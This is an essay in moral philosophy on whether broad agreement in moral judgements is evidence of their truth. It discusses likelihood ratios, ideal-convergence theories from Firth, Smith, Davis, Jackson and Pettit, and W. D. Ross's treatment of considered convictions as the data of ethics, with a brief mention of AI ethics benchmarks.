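# When agreement in ordinary moral judgements is evidence of moral truth

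## What it means for moral agreement to be evidence

A moral judgement is a person's verdict that an act, person or policy is right, wrong, good or bad. People disagree about capital punishment, euthanasia, abortion and eating meat, but they hardly differ on some other matters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021), more or less everyone who studies ethics accepts that pain is bad and that parents have a responsibility to take care of their children. Philosophers dispute whether such agreement is evidence, that is, whether many people sharing a moral judgement is a reason to think it true.

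On ordinary factual questions, agreement is often evidence of truth. If twenty people separately count the steps of a tower and all get 199, the tower almost certainly has 199 steps, and anyone who doubts it can count them again. Moral judgements cannot be checked in this way, because no instrument detects wrongness. Someone who doubts the common opinion about cruelty can only think harder or ask more people, and both produce more moral judgements.

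Sextus Empiricus, an ancient sceptic, observed that people disagree about what is good and bad, and concluded that nothing is good or bad by nature. A later argument starts from agreement instead. If people with different upbringings and interests reach the same moral judgement, they may do so because it is correct. How strongly their agreement supports this explanation depends on what moral truth is and on how they formed their judgements.

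Developers score AI systems on ethics benchmarks, which are sets of moral questions. Most builders of these benchmarks use human agreement as the answer key, so they need to know when agreement is evidence of moral truth. If it is poor evidence, a high score shows only that a system's answers match common opinion.

### Three cases

One example is the judgement that cruelty for fun is wrong. It is about as close to universal as a moral judgement is likely to be, and people don't need to weigh competing considerations to reach it, since the cruel person's amusement hardly counts as a reason for the cruelty.

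Another is that a person may break a minor promise to help an injured stranger. The case comes from *The Right and the Good* (1930), in which the British philosopher W. D. Ross imagined that he had promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose, and then found that he could prevent a serious accident or help its victims by breaking the promise. He thought he would be justified in breaking it. Most people would probably agree, though in this case the promise does count against going to help.

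The last is that slavery is acceptable. Many people once believed this, and very few do now. The old agreement can't have been complete, since enslaved people had good reason to dissent, but it was wide enough to support laws and economies. Anyone who thinks agreement is evidence of moral truth has to address this case.

### Whose agreement, and agreement on what

Actual agreement is agreement among people as they are, which a survey can measure. Ideal convergence is the agreement people would reach if they were fully informed, consistent and free of errors in reasoning. In *An Alternative to Relativism*, Davis describes the ideal as a situation in which everyone is aware of every relevant consideration, and nobody has made a slip in logic, forgotten something, overlooked evidence or weighed it in a biased way. Everyone must also know that all this is true of everyone else. Davis calls a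 moral disagreement deep if it would remain even under these conditions. Other philosophers call such disagreements "radical" or "faultless".

Actual agreement and ideal convergence can each occur without the other. People once agreed about slavery, but it is hard to believe that they would have kept agreeing had they known more and reasoned better. Conversely, two people may argue for years about the death penalty only because they hold different beliefs about its effect on the crime rate, and would agree if they had the facts.

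Nobody has observed ideal convergence, so any claim about it is an inference from how people judge now or how their judgements have changed. The inference is also shaky because philosophers disagree about what counts as a shortcoming. Many see emotion as distorting moral judgement, for instance, while others think it sometimes helps people see what matters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on disagreement, confident estimates of how much existing disagreement is deep may be premature until such questions are answered.

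We can also distinguish agreement on a verdict, such as "break the promise", from agreement on the considerations behind it. Ross called such a consideration a *prima facie* duty. It counts in favour of an act, as having made a promise does, but other considerations can outweigh it. In the accident case, the promise still counts even though it is outweighed. Ross thought that a person who rightly breaks it will still feel some compunction and ought to make it up to the friend somehow.

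People who agree about which considerations matter can still reach different verdicts. Those who all accept that promises and injured strangers matter will begin to disagree when the promise is more important and the injury less serious, as when helping a stranger with a sprained ankle would mean breaking a promise to attend a friend's wedding. Differences between societies may sometimes have a similar explanation. Some societies accept polygamy and others condemn it, but if their circumstances differ enough, both verdicts could rest on the same basic principles.

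People can also agree on a verdict but disagree about the reasons for it. Ross's main opponent was the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore, who held that the right act is always the one that produces the most good. Both would tell the promiser to help the stranger. On Moore's theory the reason is that helping does more good, whereas Ross's reason was that in these circumstances relieving distress is "more of a duty" than keeping a trivial appointment. Ross imagined a case in which keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, while another act would produce 1,001 units for somebody else, with all other consequences equal. Moore's theory requires breaking the promise for one extra unit, and Ross thought it plain that nobody really believes this. A survey limited to the accident would record Ross and Moore as agreeing and miss nearly all of their disagreement.

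Agreement on considerations may be stronger or weaker evidence of moral truth than agreement on verdicts. Ross thought the general principles of duty were certain, but that every verdict on a particular act was only probable opinion.

### When agreement counts as evidence

Something is evidence for a claim when it is more probable if the claim is true than if the claim is false. The likelihood ratio, which is the first probability divided by the second, measures how much more probable it is.

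Suppose, purely for illustration, that people come to agree widely on a moral judgement with probability 0.8 when it is true and with probability 0.4 when it is false. The ratio is 0.8 / 0.4 = 2. To use it, multiply the odds one gave the judgement beforehand by the ratio:

odds after learning of the agreement = odds before × likelihood ratio

Someone who began with even odds ends with odds of 2 to 1, a probability of about 67%. Counting cases gives the same result. If half of 200 judgements are true, and people agree on 80 of the true ones and 40 of the false ones, then 80 of the 120 judgements they agree on are true, or about 67%.

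If agreement is evidence for a judgement, a lack of agreement must be evidence against it. With the same figures, a lack of agreement has probability 0.2 if the judgement is true and 0.6 if it is false. This ratio of one third lowers even odds to 1 to 3, or a probability of 25%.

Agreement is no evidence of truth if people would agree just as readily on a false judgement as on a true one. Imagine a country whose rulers teach whatever moral code suits them and punish dissent, so that the probability of agreement is 0.99 whether the code is right or wrong. The ratio is 0.99 / 0.99 = 1, so even odds stay even, although the agreement is nearly unanimous. Less common agreement can be stronger evidence. If people widely agree on 30% of true judgements but only 10% of false ones, the ratio is 3.

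The effect also depends on where one starts:

| Probability before | Ratio 0.5 | Ratio 1 | Ratio 2 | Ratio 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 10% | 18% | 53% |
| 50% | 33% | 50% | 67% | 91% |
| 90% | 82% | 90% | 95% | 99% |

Nearly everyone is already sure of a judgement like the one about cruelty, so learning that others agree can add very little to their confidence. It could make more difference in the promise case, or on a question where someone has no firm opinion.

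The figures of 0.8 and 0.4 are assumptions, and nobody knows the real ones, but the test still applies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic*, the law that connects likelihoods with support still holds for each person when people assign different likelihoods. Two people can therefore accept the same rule and the same survey but draw different conclusions, because one thinks false moral judgements seldom win wide agreement and the other thinks they often do. Slavery shows that the probability of agreement on a false judgement is above zero, but a single case does not show how large it is. A shared source of error, such as a common upbringing, could bring it close to the probability of agreement on a true judgement.

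Estimating these probabilities is harder in ethics than elsewhere. Researchers can compare forecasts with the actual weather to find out how often forecasters agree on a wrong forecast. To do the same for moral judgements, they would need a list of wrong judgements compiled without relying on agreement.

The meaning of the lower figure is also puzzling. Ross believed that the basic principles of duty hold in any possible universe that contains moral agents. If he was right, and the wrongness of cruelty for fun is one of those principles, then it could not have been false, and it seems to make no sense to ask what people would have thought if it had been. The count of 200 judgements suggests that one can instead ask how often people agree on false judgements of the same general kind, formed in the same general way, without imagining a world in which cruelty is fine. But somebody has to choose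 the kind, and a critic who groups the judgement about cruelty with the old judgement about slavery will get a much lower ratio than a defender who separates them.

### What "true" might mean

All of this assumes that moral judgements can be true or false, which philosophers also dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) sorts the main positions by how they answer two questions: whether moral claims purport to report facts, and whether any of those claims are true.

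Moral realists answer yes to both questions, and usually add that the truth of a moral claim does not depend on what anyone thinks of it. Constructivists also accept that there are moral truths, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) defines their view as holding that these truths depend on what rational agents would agree to under specified conditions. The same encyclopedia's *Moral Relativism* defines relativism as the view that moral judgements are true or justified only relative to the moral standard of some person or group.

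According to expressivism, calling an act wrong expresses an attitude towards it rather than stating a fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* illustrates the idea with A. J. Ayer, who held that saying "Stealing money is wrong" is like saying "Stealing money!!" in a disapproving tone. Later expressivists have tried to recover a sense in which moral judgements can be true. Error theorists think that people do try to state facts when they make moral judgements, but that these judgements are never true because there are no moral facts. They regard talk of wrongness much as an atheist regards talk of God.

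Whether past agreement that slavery was acceptable was mistaken can depend on whether moral truth is relative to a society. A realist can say that the people who once accepted slavery agreed on a falsehood. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism*, critics complain that a relativist must call slavery just by the norms of a slave society. If so, the agreement was not mistaken by the only standard that applied to it. Relativists typically reply that one can criticise another society without a standard above both.

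### Supporting a judgement and supporting realism

People often confuse the claim that agreement supports the judgement that cruelty for fun is wrong with the claim that agreement supports moral realism. Each claim has its own likelihood ratio. The ratio for the judgement compares how probable the agreement is if cruelty for fun is wrong with how probable it is if cruelty for fun is not wrong. The ratio for realism compares how probable the actual level of moral agreement is if there are moral facts independent of human opinion with how probable it is if there are none.

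Agreement can support a moral judgement without supporting moral realism, as an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on anti-realism helps to show. A diamond consists of carbon whatever anyone thinks, and everybody could be wrong about it, but whether it is worth $1,000 depends on what people think. If all the dealers agree on $1,000, their agreement is excellent evidence of the price but no evidence that prices exist independently of buyers and sellers. Similarly, a constructivist can take wide agreement that cruelty is wrong as a sign of what rational agents would agree to, and so as support for the judgement, without becoming a realist. A realist can also think agreement a poor guide, since everybody could be mistaken about facts that do not depend on human opinion.

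Some philosophers argue from moral agreement to realism. Hassan (2019), in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, traces one such argument to Michael Smith, who pointed out in 1994 that moral argument has tended to bring people to agree on questions that once divided them, such as slavery. Smith held that the best explanation is that they were converging on moral truths. Michael Huemer has similarly argued that slavery ended because it was unjust. Hassan objects that people can come to agree for reasons unrelated to truth, such as skilful rhetoric and the fear of standing out, so realists must first show from history that these did not produce the agreement.

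The existence of moral facts does not imply that people will agree about them, just as the existence of distant planets does not imply that people will agree about those. Realism predicts agreement only if we add that people can discover the moral facts, at least in favourable conditions. Most realists are willing to add this. On a different assumption, agreement can count against realism. Sauer (2019), in *The Argument from Agreement*, contends that if moral facts were independent of human minds we should expect a great deal of moral disagreement, that we do not in fact find much, and that moral realism is therefore false. In terms of the test, he puts the likelihood ratio for realism below 1. A constructivist could accept his whole argument and remain as sure as before that cruelty for fun is wrong.

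## The view that moral truth is where informed judges would agree

The view that Davis calls convergentism, and regards as the common-sense picture of moral belief, links agreement most closely to moral truth. It holds that moral beliefs can be true or false, that a true one is true for everybody and not only relative to some society or set of norms, and that everyone would arrive at the moral truth in ideal conditions, so no moral disagreement is deep.

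Davis believes the last claim is false, but the view has attractions. It allows that a whole society can be wrong about slavery, because moral truth depends on what its members would think in ideal conditions, not on what they do think. It also makes moral truth something we can hope to discover, since the ideal judges are people much like us who have the facts and make no mistakes. Two people who disagree can therefore look for the missing fact or bad inference and expect that finding it will help resolve their disagreement.

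### Whether ideal agreement makes a judgement true or finds it true

Convergentists can differ over why ideal judges would agree on moral truths. In the constitutive version, their agreement makes a judgement true, much as a diamond is worth $1,000 because buyers and sellers agree on that price. In the tracking version, the judgement is true whether or not they agree, and they agree because each detects that it is true, just as people who carefully count the steps of a tower get the same number.

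Firth (1951), in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer*, proposed a well-known constitutive theory that explains moral claims by how an ideal observer would react to the act in question. Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, stresses that on such theories an act is right because the observer would approve of it, rather than the observer merely noticing that it is already right.

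According to a summary of the theory on the website of EPFL, a Swiss university, Firth's observer knows every nonmoral fact, is "omnipercipient" (roughly, able to picture everything vividly), has no personal interest in the outcome, is dispassionate and consistent, and is normal in all other respects. If the observer also knew every moral fact, the theory would be circular, because it would explain wrongness in terms of somebody's knowledge of wrongness.

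Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) replaced an observer's reactions with desires. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) restates the theory as the claim that something is desirable for its own sake if and only if everyone would want it for its own sake were their beliefs and desires immune to reasoned criticism. According to Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, Smith required such people to have no false beliefs, to have all the relevant true ones, and to deliberate correctly. Correct deliberation includes imagining the options properly, being free of depression and apathy, and caring whether one's desires are coherent and justified.

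Smith required that all possible beings with desires immune to criticism would want the same things. He thought agreement among all actual people was not enough. If they all wanted only one thing for its own sake, that the world contain as much pleasure as possible, they would agree completely, but only by accident. They might all have wanted something else, and then the moral facts would have been different.

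Smith's view allows some people to prefer beer and others wine. He treated a preference for beer as part of a person's circumstances, and everyone can agree that people in those circumstances have a reason to choose beer. But Sobel shows that moral preferences can't all work in this way, using a contrast from the philosopher Allan Gibbard. Gibbard dislikes spinach but is willing to eat it if he comes to like it. He also opposes cruelty, and wants not to be cruel even if he comes to want to be cruel. For the judgement about cruelty to pass Smith's test, all fully rational agents would have to share Gibbard's attitude to cruelty.

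Frank Jackson reached a constitutive theory through an account of what moral words mean. In *Moral Functionalism*, Jackson and Pettit (2023) hold that a word such as "right" gets its meaning from its place in folk morality, the network of ordinary moral opinion. Some of these opinions connect acts with verdicts (killing is typically wrong). Others connect verdicts with each other (what is best is always permissible) or with behaviour (people who believe they ought to stop eating meat tend to become vegetarians). On their view, an act is right if it has whatever property fits the place of "right" in the network.

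Present folk morality is inconsistent and contains attitudes that people should give up. For example, people often give conflicting first responses to variations on the trolley problem, in which someone can save several people from a runaway trolley at the cost of another person's life. Jackson and Pettit therefore tie the meaning of moral words to *mature* folk morality, the theory that people will converge on once they have dealt with such faults. Suppose utilitarians, who judge acts by how much happiness they produce, convinced everyone after careful thought that it is sometimes right to punish the innocent, and answered all the other famous objections. Jackson and Pettit think this would vindicate utilitarianism, and that nobody could ask for further vindication.

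Michael Huemer holds a tracking view. Hassan reports that Huemer thinks people can discover moral truths by reason, much as they discover mathematical ones, if they overcome their biases. If moral views had not converged at all over centuries or millennia, Huemer would count that as a reason to doubt that there are objective moral facts.

The constitutive version makes the link between ideal agreement and truth certain, but it gives us less reason to expect that ideal judges would agree. If nothing apart from the judges makes a moral judgement true, they have no common object that would lead them to the same verdict. The tracking version supplies one, but its defenders have to explain how anybody detects moral facts. On either version, actual people can only detect moral truth, not determine it. Even if cruelty is wrong because ideal judges would agree that it is, agreement among people in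 a survey at most indicates what those judges would say.

### The step from actual agreement to truth

A convergentist who treats actual agreement as evidence can set out the reasoning as follows:

1. People as they are widely agree on a certain moral judgement.
2. If people as they are widely agree on a moral judgement, judges in ideal conditions would probably agree on it too.
3. If judges in ideal conditions would agree on a moral judgement, it is true (on the constitutive version) or very probably true (on the tracking version).
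4. So the judgement is probably true.

Suppose people now widely agree on 100 moral judgements, and ideal judges would agree on 70 of them. On the constitutive version, exactly those 70 are true. On the tracking version, if ideal judges are right about 90% of those 70, then 63 of them are true, and some of the other 30 may also be true if ideal judges would miss them. In this example, more judgements are lost in going from actual agreement to ideal convergence (30) than in going from ideal convergence to truth (seven).

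Actual agreement is evidence that ideal judges would agree only if people agree more often on judgements that ideal judges would accept than on judgements that ideal judges would not accept. History gives some help in estimating this, since people have sometimes agreed on a judgement and then given it up when they learned more.

Kawall defends something close to the premise that actual agreement predicts agreement among ideal judges. Critics such as Linda Zagzebski and Geoffrey Sayre-McCord doubt that ordinary people could anticipate the reactions of an omniscient being. Kawall replies that we can predict how a bat will react without having its powers of echolocation. He argues that in most moral cases people can learn the relevant facts, and that by talking with others they can discover biases they would never notice alone. They can also look to admirable people, such as his example of Dorothy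 Day, who helped to found the Catholic Worker movement and opened a house for homeless people in New York in 1933.

An omniscient observer might conceivably judge a white lie by the weather on a planet of Alpha Centauri. Kawall thinks this no more worth worrying about than the evil demons that philosophers invent to cast doubt on all knowledge. Day and people like her did not treat such facts as relevant, so anyone who thinks an ideal observer would must give a reason. This is a good answer to worries about exotic facts, but a weaker one to worries about ordinary facts, because the people who accepted slavery did not know about the lives of people living near them, or took no notice.

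The premise is therefore more plausible for some agreements than for others. It seems to matter most whether the judgement has survived criticism and whether people have kept agreeing as they learned more of the relevant facts. Ideal judges would have considered every objection, so a judgement that has kept its support through serious attacks partly meets that standard, whereas one that nobody was free to question does not. Similarly, the more facts people have learned without changing their minds, the fewer remain that could change them. David Brink, whom Hassan cites, holds that "informed and reflective change" in people's moral views is also some evidence of moral progress.

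Who takes part also matters. People subjected to a practice know things about it that others don't, and they have a motive to find the arguments against it, while people who benefit from the practice have a motive not to look for them. An agreement that includes both groups is less likely to depend on something that one of them has overlooked.

The judgement that cruelty for fun is wrong does well on all of this. More knowledge of what the victims feel would only strengthen it, the victims already accept it, and it is hard to think of a factual discovery that would make people give it up. If the ideal judges are human beings, or observers who, like Firth's, are otherwise normal, we can be fairly confident that they would agree. We can be less confident about every possible rational being, because someone could apparently know all about the suffering of others, reason without error and still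 enjoy it.

In the promise case, further facts, such as that an ambulance had already arrived, could change the verdict, but they would change it in the same way for nearly everyone. The agreement is probably stable because the two considerations are so unequal. In the case of the wedding and the sprained ankle, people with identical information might still weigh the two differently. So agreement that promises and injuries both matter is a better guide to what ideal judges would say than a bare majority on how to weigh them.

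The old agreement about slavery falls far short of agreement among informed judges. Enslaved people had no proper part in the debate, defenders of slavery held false beliefs about them, and in many places critics spoke at some risk. A convergentist can point out these defects without first assuming that slavery is wrong, which is a strength of the view. But the defects are much easier to see in hindsight. Many defenders of slavery no doubt thought themselves well informed, and people today may be just as blind to defects in their own debates, such as the fact that animals can never take part in the debate about eating them.

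### Smith's argument from past moral debate

Smith also inferred from past moral argument that fully rational people would converge in their desires, because he thought that people had been converging on truths they could work out by reasoning. Hassan quotes three points Smith made against the sceptic. First, there is entrenched moral agreement as well as entrenched disagreement. Second, moral argument helped to remove past disagreements that were just as entrenched as today's, such as those over slavery, workers' rights, women's rights and democracy. Third, when a present dispute looks hopeless, we can often explain why in a way that does not count against agreement among fully rational people, for instance by pointing to bad reasoning.

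The argument extrapolates: partial improvements in information and reasoning have reduced disagreement, so complete improvement would remove it. That would support the convergentist's claim that ideal judges would agree, but it does not show that they would agree with *us*, and Smith's own examples give some reason to doubt that they would. People once widely agreed that slavery was acceptable and that women should not vote, and debate broke up those agreements. This history suggests that debate settles moral questions, but also that wide agreement can be a poor guide to how debate will settle them. A defender can reasonably reply that those agreements had never faced open debate, whereas the ones that replaced them had. On that reply, though, only agreements that people have reached through debate count as evidence.

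Sobel doubts that we can learn much about ideal debates from past ones, even in these cases. The arguments that produced agreement often contained errors of fact and logic, and speakers often addressed them to people who were in no position to object. The parties also usually shared a moral education and a moral vocabulary. People who already use words like "cruel", which both describe and condemn, agree about a good deal before they argue, and debate may only help them notice this.

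To support his conclusion about all rational agents, Smith would need a series of cases in which radically different cultures came to agree for the right reasons. Agreement among all living humans would not be enough. If it were, Sobel remarks, people could make themselves right by killing dissenters. Sobel also finds a tension between Smith's optimism and his agreement with Derek Parfit that belief in God had held back moral reasoning and that non-religious ethics is still at an early stage. If Parfit is right, past agreement that rested on religious authority is poor evidence of how well-informed people reason. His point gives some reason not to rule out future agreement, but it weakens the inference from past agreement.

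These objections weaken Smith's conclusion more than they weaken the modest claim that actual agreement sometimes predicts ideal agreement among human beings. That claim does not require agreement on everything, or agreement from radically different starting points. It still requires some reason to think that facts and arguments produced much of the actual agreement.

### What Smith changed

In his 2024 retrospective, Smith calls his earlier book's attempt to vindicate morality a failure. The problem is with a method called reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their general principles and their judgements about cases until they fit together. Smith had expected that people who did this well would come to have the same moral beliefs, and therefore the same desires. But the method's results can be no better than the beliefs people start with.

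Smith illustrates the problem with two imaginary philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon. Both are excellent reasoners, and each has considered the other's starting points and found grounds to reject them. Shinger ends up a utilitarian and Shcanlon a contractualist, who judges acts by principles that people could not reasonably reject. To decide which of them is an ideal reasoner, Smith would have to decide whose starting points are credible. He could not choose the ones that lead to the moral facts, because he was using the agreement of ideal reasoners to establish that there are any moral facts. In 1994 he had tried to disqualify reasoners guilty of "group-think" or intellectual arrogance. He now concedes that he never showed how to identify these faults without assuming which conclusions ideal reasoners would reach.

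Smith still defends a necessary convergence, but a smaller one, and he argues for it from the nature of agency. An agent acts on its desires and on its beliefs about how to satisfy them. We can rank agents by how well they do this, just as we can rank parasites by how well they feed off their hosts. An ideal agent does what it has most reason to do, and does so robustly, so it would still do so if circumstances were different. Its present self may threaten this by wrecking the plans of its later self, and other agents may threaten it by interfering. Smith argues that agents are most secure against both threats if every ideal agent wants everyone to have the capacities to gain knowledge and satisfy desires, and wants not to interfere with anyone's use of them. He concludes that all possible ideal agents share a desire to help and a desire not to interfere.

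They need not share anything else. Smith now says he was wrong to make non-moral reasons depend on convergence. This deals with Sobel's objection that, under the old theory, a person would have no reason even to avoid pain or to choose a flavour of ice cream they liked if there were no universal convergence.

If Smith's new argument works, it shows that cruelty for fun and slavery are wrong, since both plainly interfere with their victims. It does not settle the promise case. Smith admits that the content and weight of the two reasons remain extremely vague, and he expects people to make them more definite partly through further philosophy and partly by agreeing on social rules. He may also seem to have simply stipulated that an ideal agent has the desires, since he counts an agent who lacks them as defective. He replies that the desires make ideal agents more robust, and that he assumed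 nothing moral in saying so. But he postpones arguing that this is the best account of an ideal agent.

Smith's new argument relies much less on actual agreement. In 1994 he used the history of moral debate as evidence of what rational agents would want. Now he uses an account of agency to derive what they would want, and the derivation would be no better or worse if most people rejected its conclusion.

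### Describing ideal conditions without moral assumptions

Smith's difficulty with Shinger and Shcanlon is an example of a more general objection. If a defender of slavery and an abolitionist each say that ideal judges would take their side, they need a description of ideal judges that both can accept beforehand. Davis argues that the traits both might accept, such as being informed and disinterested, are not specific enough to bring any two people who have them to the same verdict. He thinks the only way to make the description specific enough is to include particular moral beliefs in it. But if judges are chosen because they condemn slavery, their agreement that slavery is wrong is not evidence that it is.

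Kawall's discussion shows how easily this can happen. He considers one version of the ideal observer that is omniscient, unimpaired and virtuous, and notes that it would need a separate account of the virtues. His use of Dorothy Day as a model raises a similar problem. Most people would accept that she is admirable, but partly because they already approve of helping the poor, so her example can't provide much independent support for the judgement that helping the poor is good.

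In a 1998 book, Jackson tied the meaning of "right" to where folk morality would end up after debate and critical reflection. Yablo replies in *Red, Bitter, Best* that future people might reach their morality through bad analogies or by giving in to self-interest, and that we would then see no reason to defer to them. We should defer, if at all, only to people who had thought things through carefully, reasonably and with due concern for everyone. But "reasonable" is itself an evaluative word. If Jackson explains it in the same way as "right", it refers to whatever people would count as reasonable after developing their present ideas in the most reasonable way, and we could not identify that way without already knowing what they would end up counting as reasonable.

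The convergentist can partly answer this by pointing to shortcomings that people on both sides of a moral dispute can recognise, such as forgetting evidence, getting a fact wrong or contradicting oneself. Davis defines ideal conditions only in terms of such faults, and does not require judges to know whether the disputed belief is true. His definition is neutral, but it leaves open whether judges who meet it will agree. It may still be enough for weighing evidence, since we usually need to know only whether one group of judges is better placed than another. A group that knows what life is like for enslaved people, for example, is better placed than one that does not.

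A defender of the tracking version could also reply that we can use clear moral cases to pick out good judges, and then consult those judges about unclear cases. People do the same in arithmetic when they trust someone with harder sums partly because that person gets easy ones right. This is acceptable as long as nobody then cites the judges' agreement as support for the clear cases. It does not help the constitutive version, which is supposed to explain what makes judgements about the clear cases true as well.

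The hardest case for either reply is someone who knows every fact about the victims and is moved by none of them. If indifference counts as a shortcoming, ideal judges will very probably condemn cruelty, but a moral assumption may have helped produce that result. If it doesn't count, convergence is less certain, even on the judgement people find most obvious.

### Disagreement that ideal conditions would not remove

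Davis defends divergentism, the view that moral beliefs can be true or false and that their truth is not relative, but that deep disagreement is possible. He argues that such disagreement is possible if no facts independent of human beings and their responses make moral judgements true, as in the constitutive version. On such theories, he thinks, moral truth depends partly on the norms that govern what people may assert. These norms require consistency, for example, and may direct people to rely on experienced, disinterested judges. Following them takes judgement at many points, such as deciding whether a counterexample is persuasive, so two people could follow them faultlessly and reach different conclusions.

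His example is an argument about abortion by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. She compared a woman who becomes pregnant despite using contraception to a homeowner whose locked window a burglar has broken through. Thomson concluded that the woman does not have to continue the pregnancy, just as the homeowner does not have to let the burglar stay. Suppose two people know all the medical facts and every argument on the subject, and have committed no fallacy, but only one of them finds the comparison convincing. Davis says that one of them is mistaken. But nobody can point to the mistake without reopening the debate about the burglar. He calls this a bare mistake because it has none of the usual causes of a false belief. Giving too much weight to one principle when it conflicts with another is also a bare mistake, so a disagreement about the wedding and the sprained ankle could involve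 one.

A convergentist may object that misjudging an argument is a malfunction like any other, so the conditions were not ideal. Davis replies that even if a future science fully described how both people reached their conclusions, we could identify the faulty process only if we already knew which conclusion was correct. We can test eyesight by checking independently whether the object is there, but the theories he is discussing provide no independent check on a moral judgement. His reply has much less force against the tracking version, which does provide one.

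Another objection is that both people should suspend judgement once they find that an equally capable person disagrees, which would end the disagreement. Davis answers that disagreement with an equal normally matters because it suggests that one person has missed or mishandled something. In his ideal conditions both know for certain that neither has, so the disagreement gives them no new reason for doubt.

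The drawback of this defence is that Davis has to say that exactly one side is right about abortion, although there is no standpoint from which anyone could show which. He compares moral argument to a game whose rules forbid a tie but never settle who won. Many convergentists would rather say that such a question has no true answer, or at least none that holds for everybody. They could still apply their account to other questions, and Davis agrees that people do not deeply disagree about everything. Even a realist who thinks that moral truth requires ideal convergence can allow exceptions. Hassan's example is whether to give 20% or 30% of one's salary to charity, and he thinks that one such dispute would not harm realism.

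Jackson and Pettit also consider what would follow if people never converged. They remain hopeful, and point out that philosophers would hardly write books and give talks on ethics if they saw no chance of convincing anyone. Yablo had already questioned this kind of inference in his discussion of Jackson's earlier book, on the grounds that hoping to find a basis for agreement is enough to explain why people argue, even if they don't *expect* to find one. Lenman similarly argues, in *Michael Smith and the Daleks*, that moral commitments need not presuppose that rational agents must converge on them. A person can oppose cruelty wholeheartedly while thinking it quite possible that some perfectly rational being would not.

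If this hope fails, Jackson and Pettit accept that there may be several mature moralities which overlap a great deal but not completely. People who held different ones would then mean somewhat different things by "right", and some of their apparent agreements and disagreements would be merely verbal. Williamson (2001), in *Ethics, supervenience and Ramsey sentences*, raises a related problem that would arise even if everyone accepted the same morality. If folk morality constrains the moral properties so weakly that some set of properties is sure to fit it, more than one set may fit, and Jackson's definition would not determine which set the moral words refer to.

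The possibility of deep disagreement affects how well an actual majority view indicates what ideal judges would believe. When people disagree about a sum, at least one of them has made a mistake, and the majority view is some guide to what they would all say after checking. Davis, a philosopher, suggests that this is not so where disagreement may be deep, because checking might not change anyone's mind. If philosophers disagree deeply, he says, the majority view in a field is no indication of what a given person would believe in ideal conditions. Near-unanimity that has lasted through open debate, as it has on cruelty, may still be a good sign of what ideal judges would say. But if 70% of people approved of eating animals that had died instantly and painlessly, ideal judges might divide in the same proportion.

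## Ross's view that considered moral convictions are the data of ethics

Ross thought that thoughtful people already know some moral truths, and that philosophers should test every moral theory against what those people know. For Ross, considered moral convictions are evidence for or against a theory, roughly as observations are in physics. He did not try to work out what judges in ideal conditions would say.

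Ross developed this view in *Foundations of Ethics* (1939), which grew out of his 1935–36 Gifford Lectures at the University of Aberdeen. In one lecture, *Theories about the Ground of Rightness*, he rejects the idea that a majority's approval could make an act right. A moral pioneer whom most people blame may expect that those people would approve of the act if they knew all the circumstances and judged truly. But the pioneer thinks they would approve because the act is right, not the other way round. On this point Ross agreed with defenders of the tracking version of convergentism.

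### From convictions to a theory

Ross held that "the moral convictions of thoughtful and well-educated people are the data of ethics". He thought it would be a mistake to base a natural science on what educated people think about its subject before they have studied it. Their opinions are interpretations of sense experience, and often bad ones, so scientists go back to the experience itself. He thought there was nothing more basic to consult in ethics, because we can find out which acts are right only by thinking about them.

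Ross held that we should discard a moral conviction only when it conflicts with others that survive reflection better, much as we treat misleading sense perceptions. When a straight stick looks bent in water, we discount how it looks because it feels straight and looks straight when we take it out. In "Introductory", the opening lecture of his later book, he describes the work as comparing convictions with each other, examining each by itself, clearing up ambiguities, and rejecting convictions that are ill-grounded or contradict better-grounded ones. He thought Socrates, Aristotle and Kant had all worked this way.

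Ross's argument with Moore shows the method in use. Moore's followers could say that we ought to keep promises because every broken promise weakens people's general confidence in promises. Ross asks us to imagine two men dying together alone, one of whom has promised to do something for the other before he dies. Nobody else will know whether he does it, so general confidence will be the same either way. If the duty came only from such effects, it would disappear in this case, and Ross suspects that anyone who thinks it does has not reflected on what a promise is. He reports that he honestly tried to give up the conviction that a promise binds in itself, and could not. He therefore rejects the theory. Giving up the conviction instead, he thinks, would be like repudiating one's experience of beauty because a theory says that only certain things can be beautiful.

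Ross accepted that moral theory had changed people's convictions in detail, and he expected most of the main ethical theories to contain some truth. In the Gifford Lectures he compared them to views of a circular object, which looks like a different ellipse from each angle. Someone who knows the object's real shape can explain why it looks the way it does from each angle, and a good moral theory would similarly explain why people with different perspectives hold the views they do.

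Ross's comparison with perception is weakest on how we check for mistakes. Touch and sight work differently, so they are unlikely to mislead us about the stick in the same way. But Ross checks a moral conviction only against other moral convictions, and the same upbringing may have produced all of them. His comparison therefore gives us good reason to reject some of our convictions when they conflict, but less reason to trust them when they fit together.

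### How a principle becomes self-evident

Ross most trusted convictions about general kinds of act. *The Right and the Good* lists *prima facie* duties to keep promises, make up for past wrongs, return services, distribute happiness according to merit, help others, improve oneself, and avoid injuring others. He did not claim that the list was complete, but he did claim that its principles are self-evident. He meant that a person who has "reached sufficient mental maturity" and thinks carefully enough about such a principle can see that it is true without proof or further evidence, even though not everybody sees it at once.

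Ross thought people come to see these principles as they come to see that two and two make four. A child finds that two matches and two more make four, then finds the same with balls on a wire, and eventually grasps that it must be so with anything. Similarly, people see that keeping one promise is *prima facie* right, then that keeping another is, until they grasp that this holds for any promise. Ross calls this intuitive induction in the Gifford lecture *The Knowledge of What Is Right*. In ordinary induction, every further white swan makes it a little more probable that the next will be white. In intuitive induction, the examples only help a person see a connection, and once they see it, they need no more examples.

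If a principle is self-evident, other people's agreement can't add much to the confidence of someone who sees that it is true. A mathematician who has followed a short proof hardly becomes more confident on hearing that a thousand others have followed it too. Ross also didn't offer agreement as an argument to people who doubted the principle about promises. He admitted that he couldn't prove it to them and could only ask them to reflect again, hoping they would come to agree.

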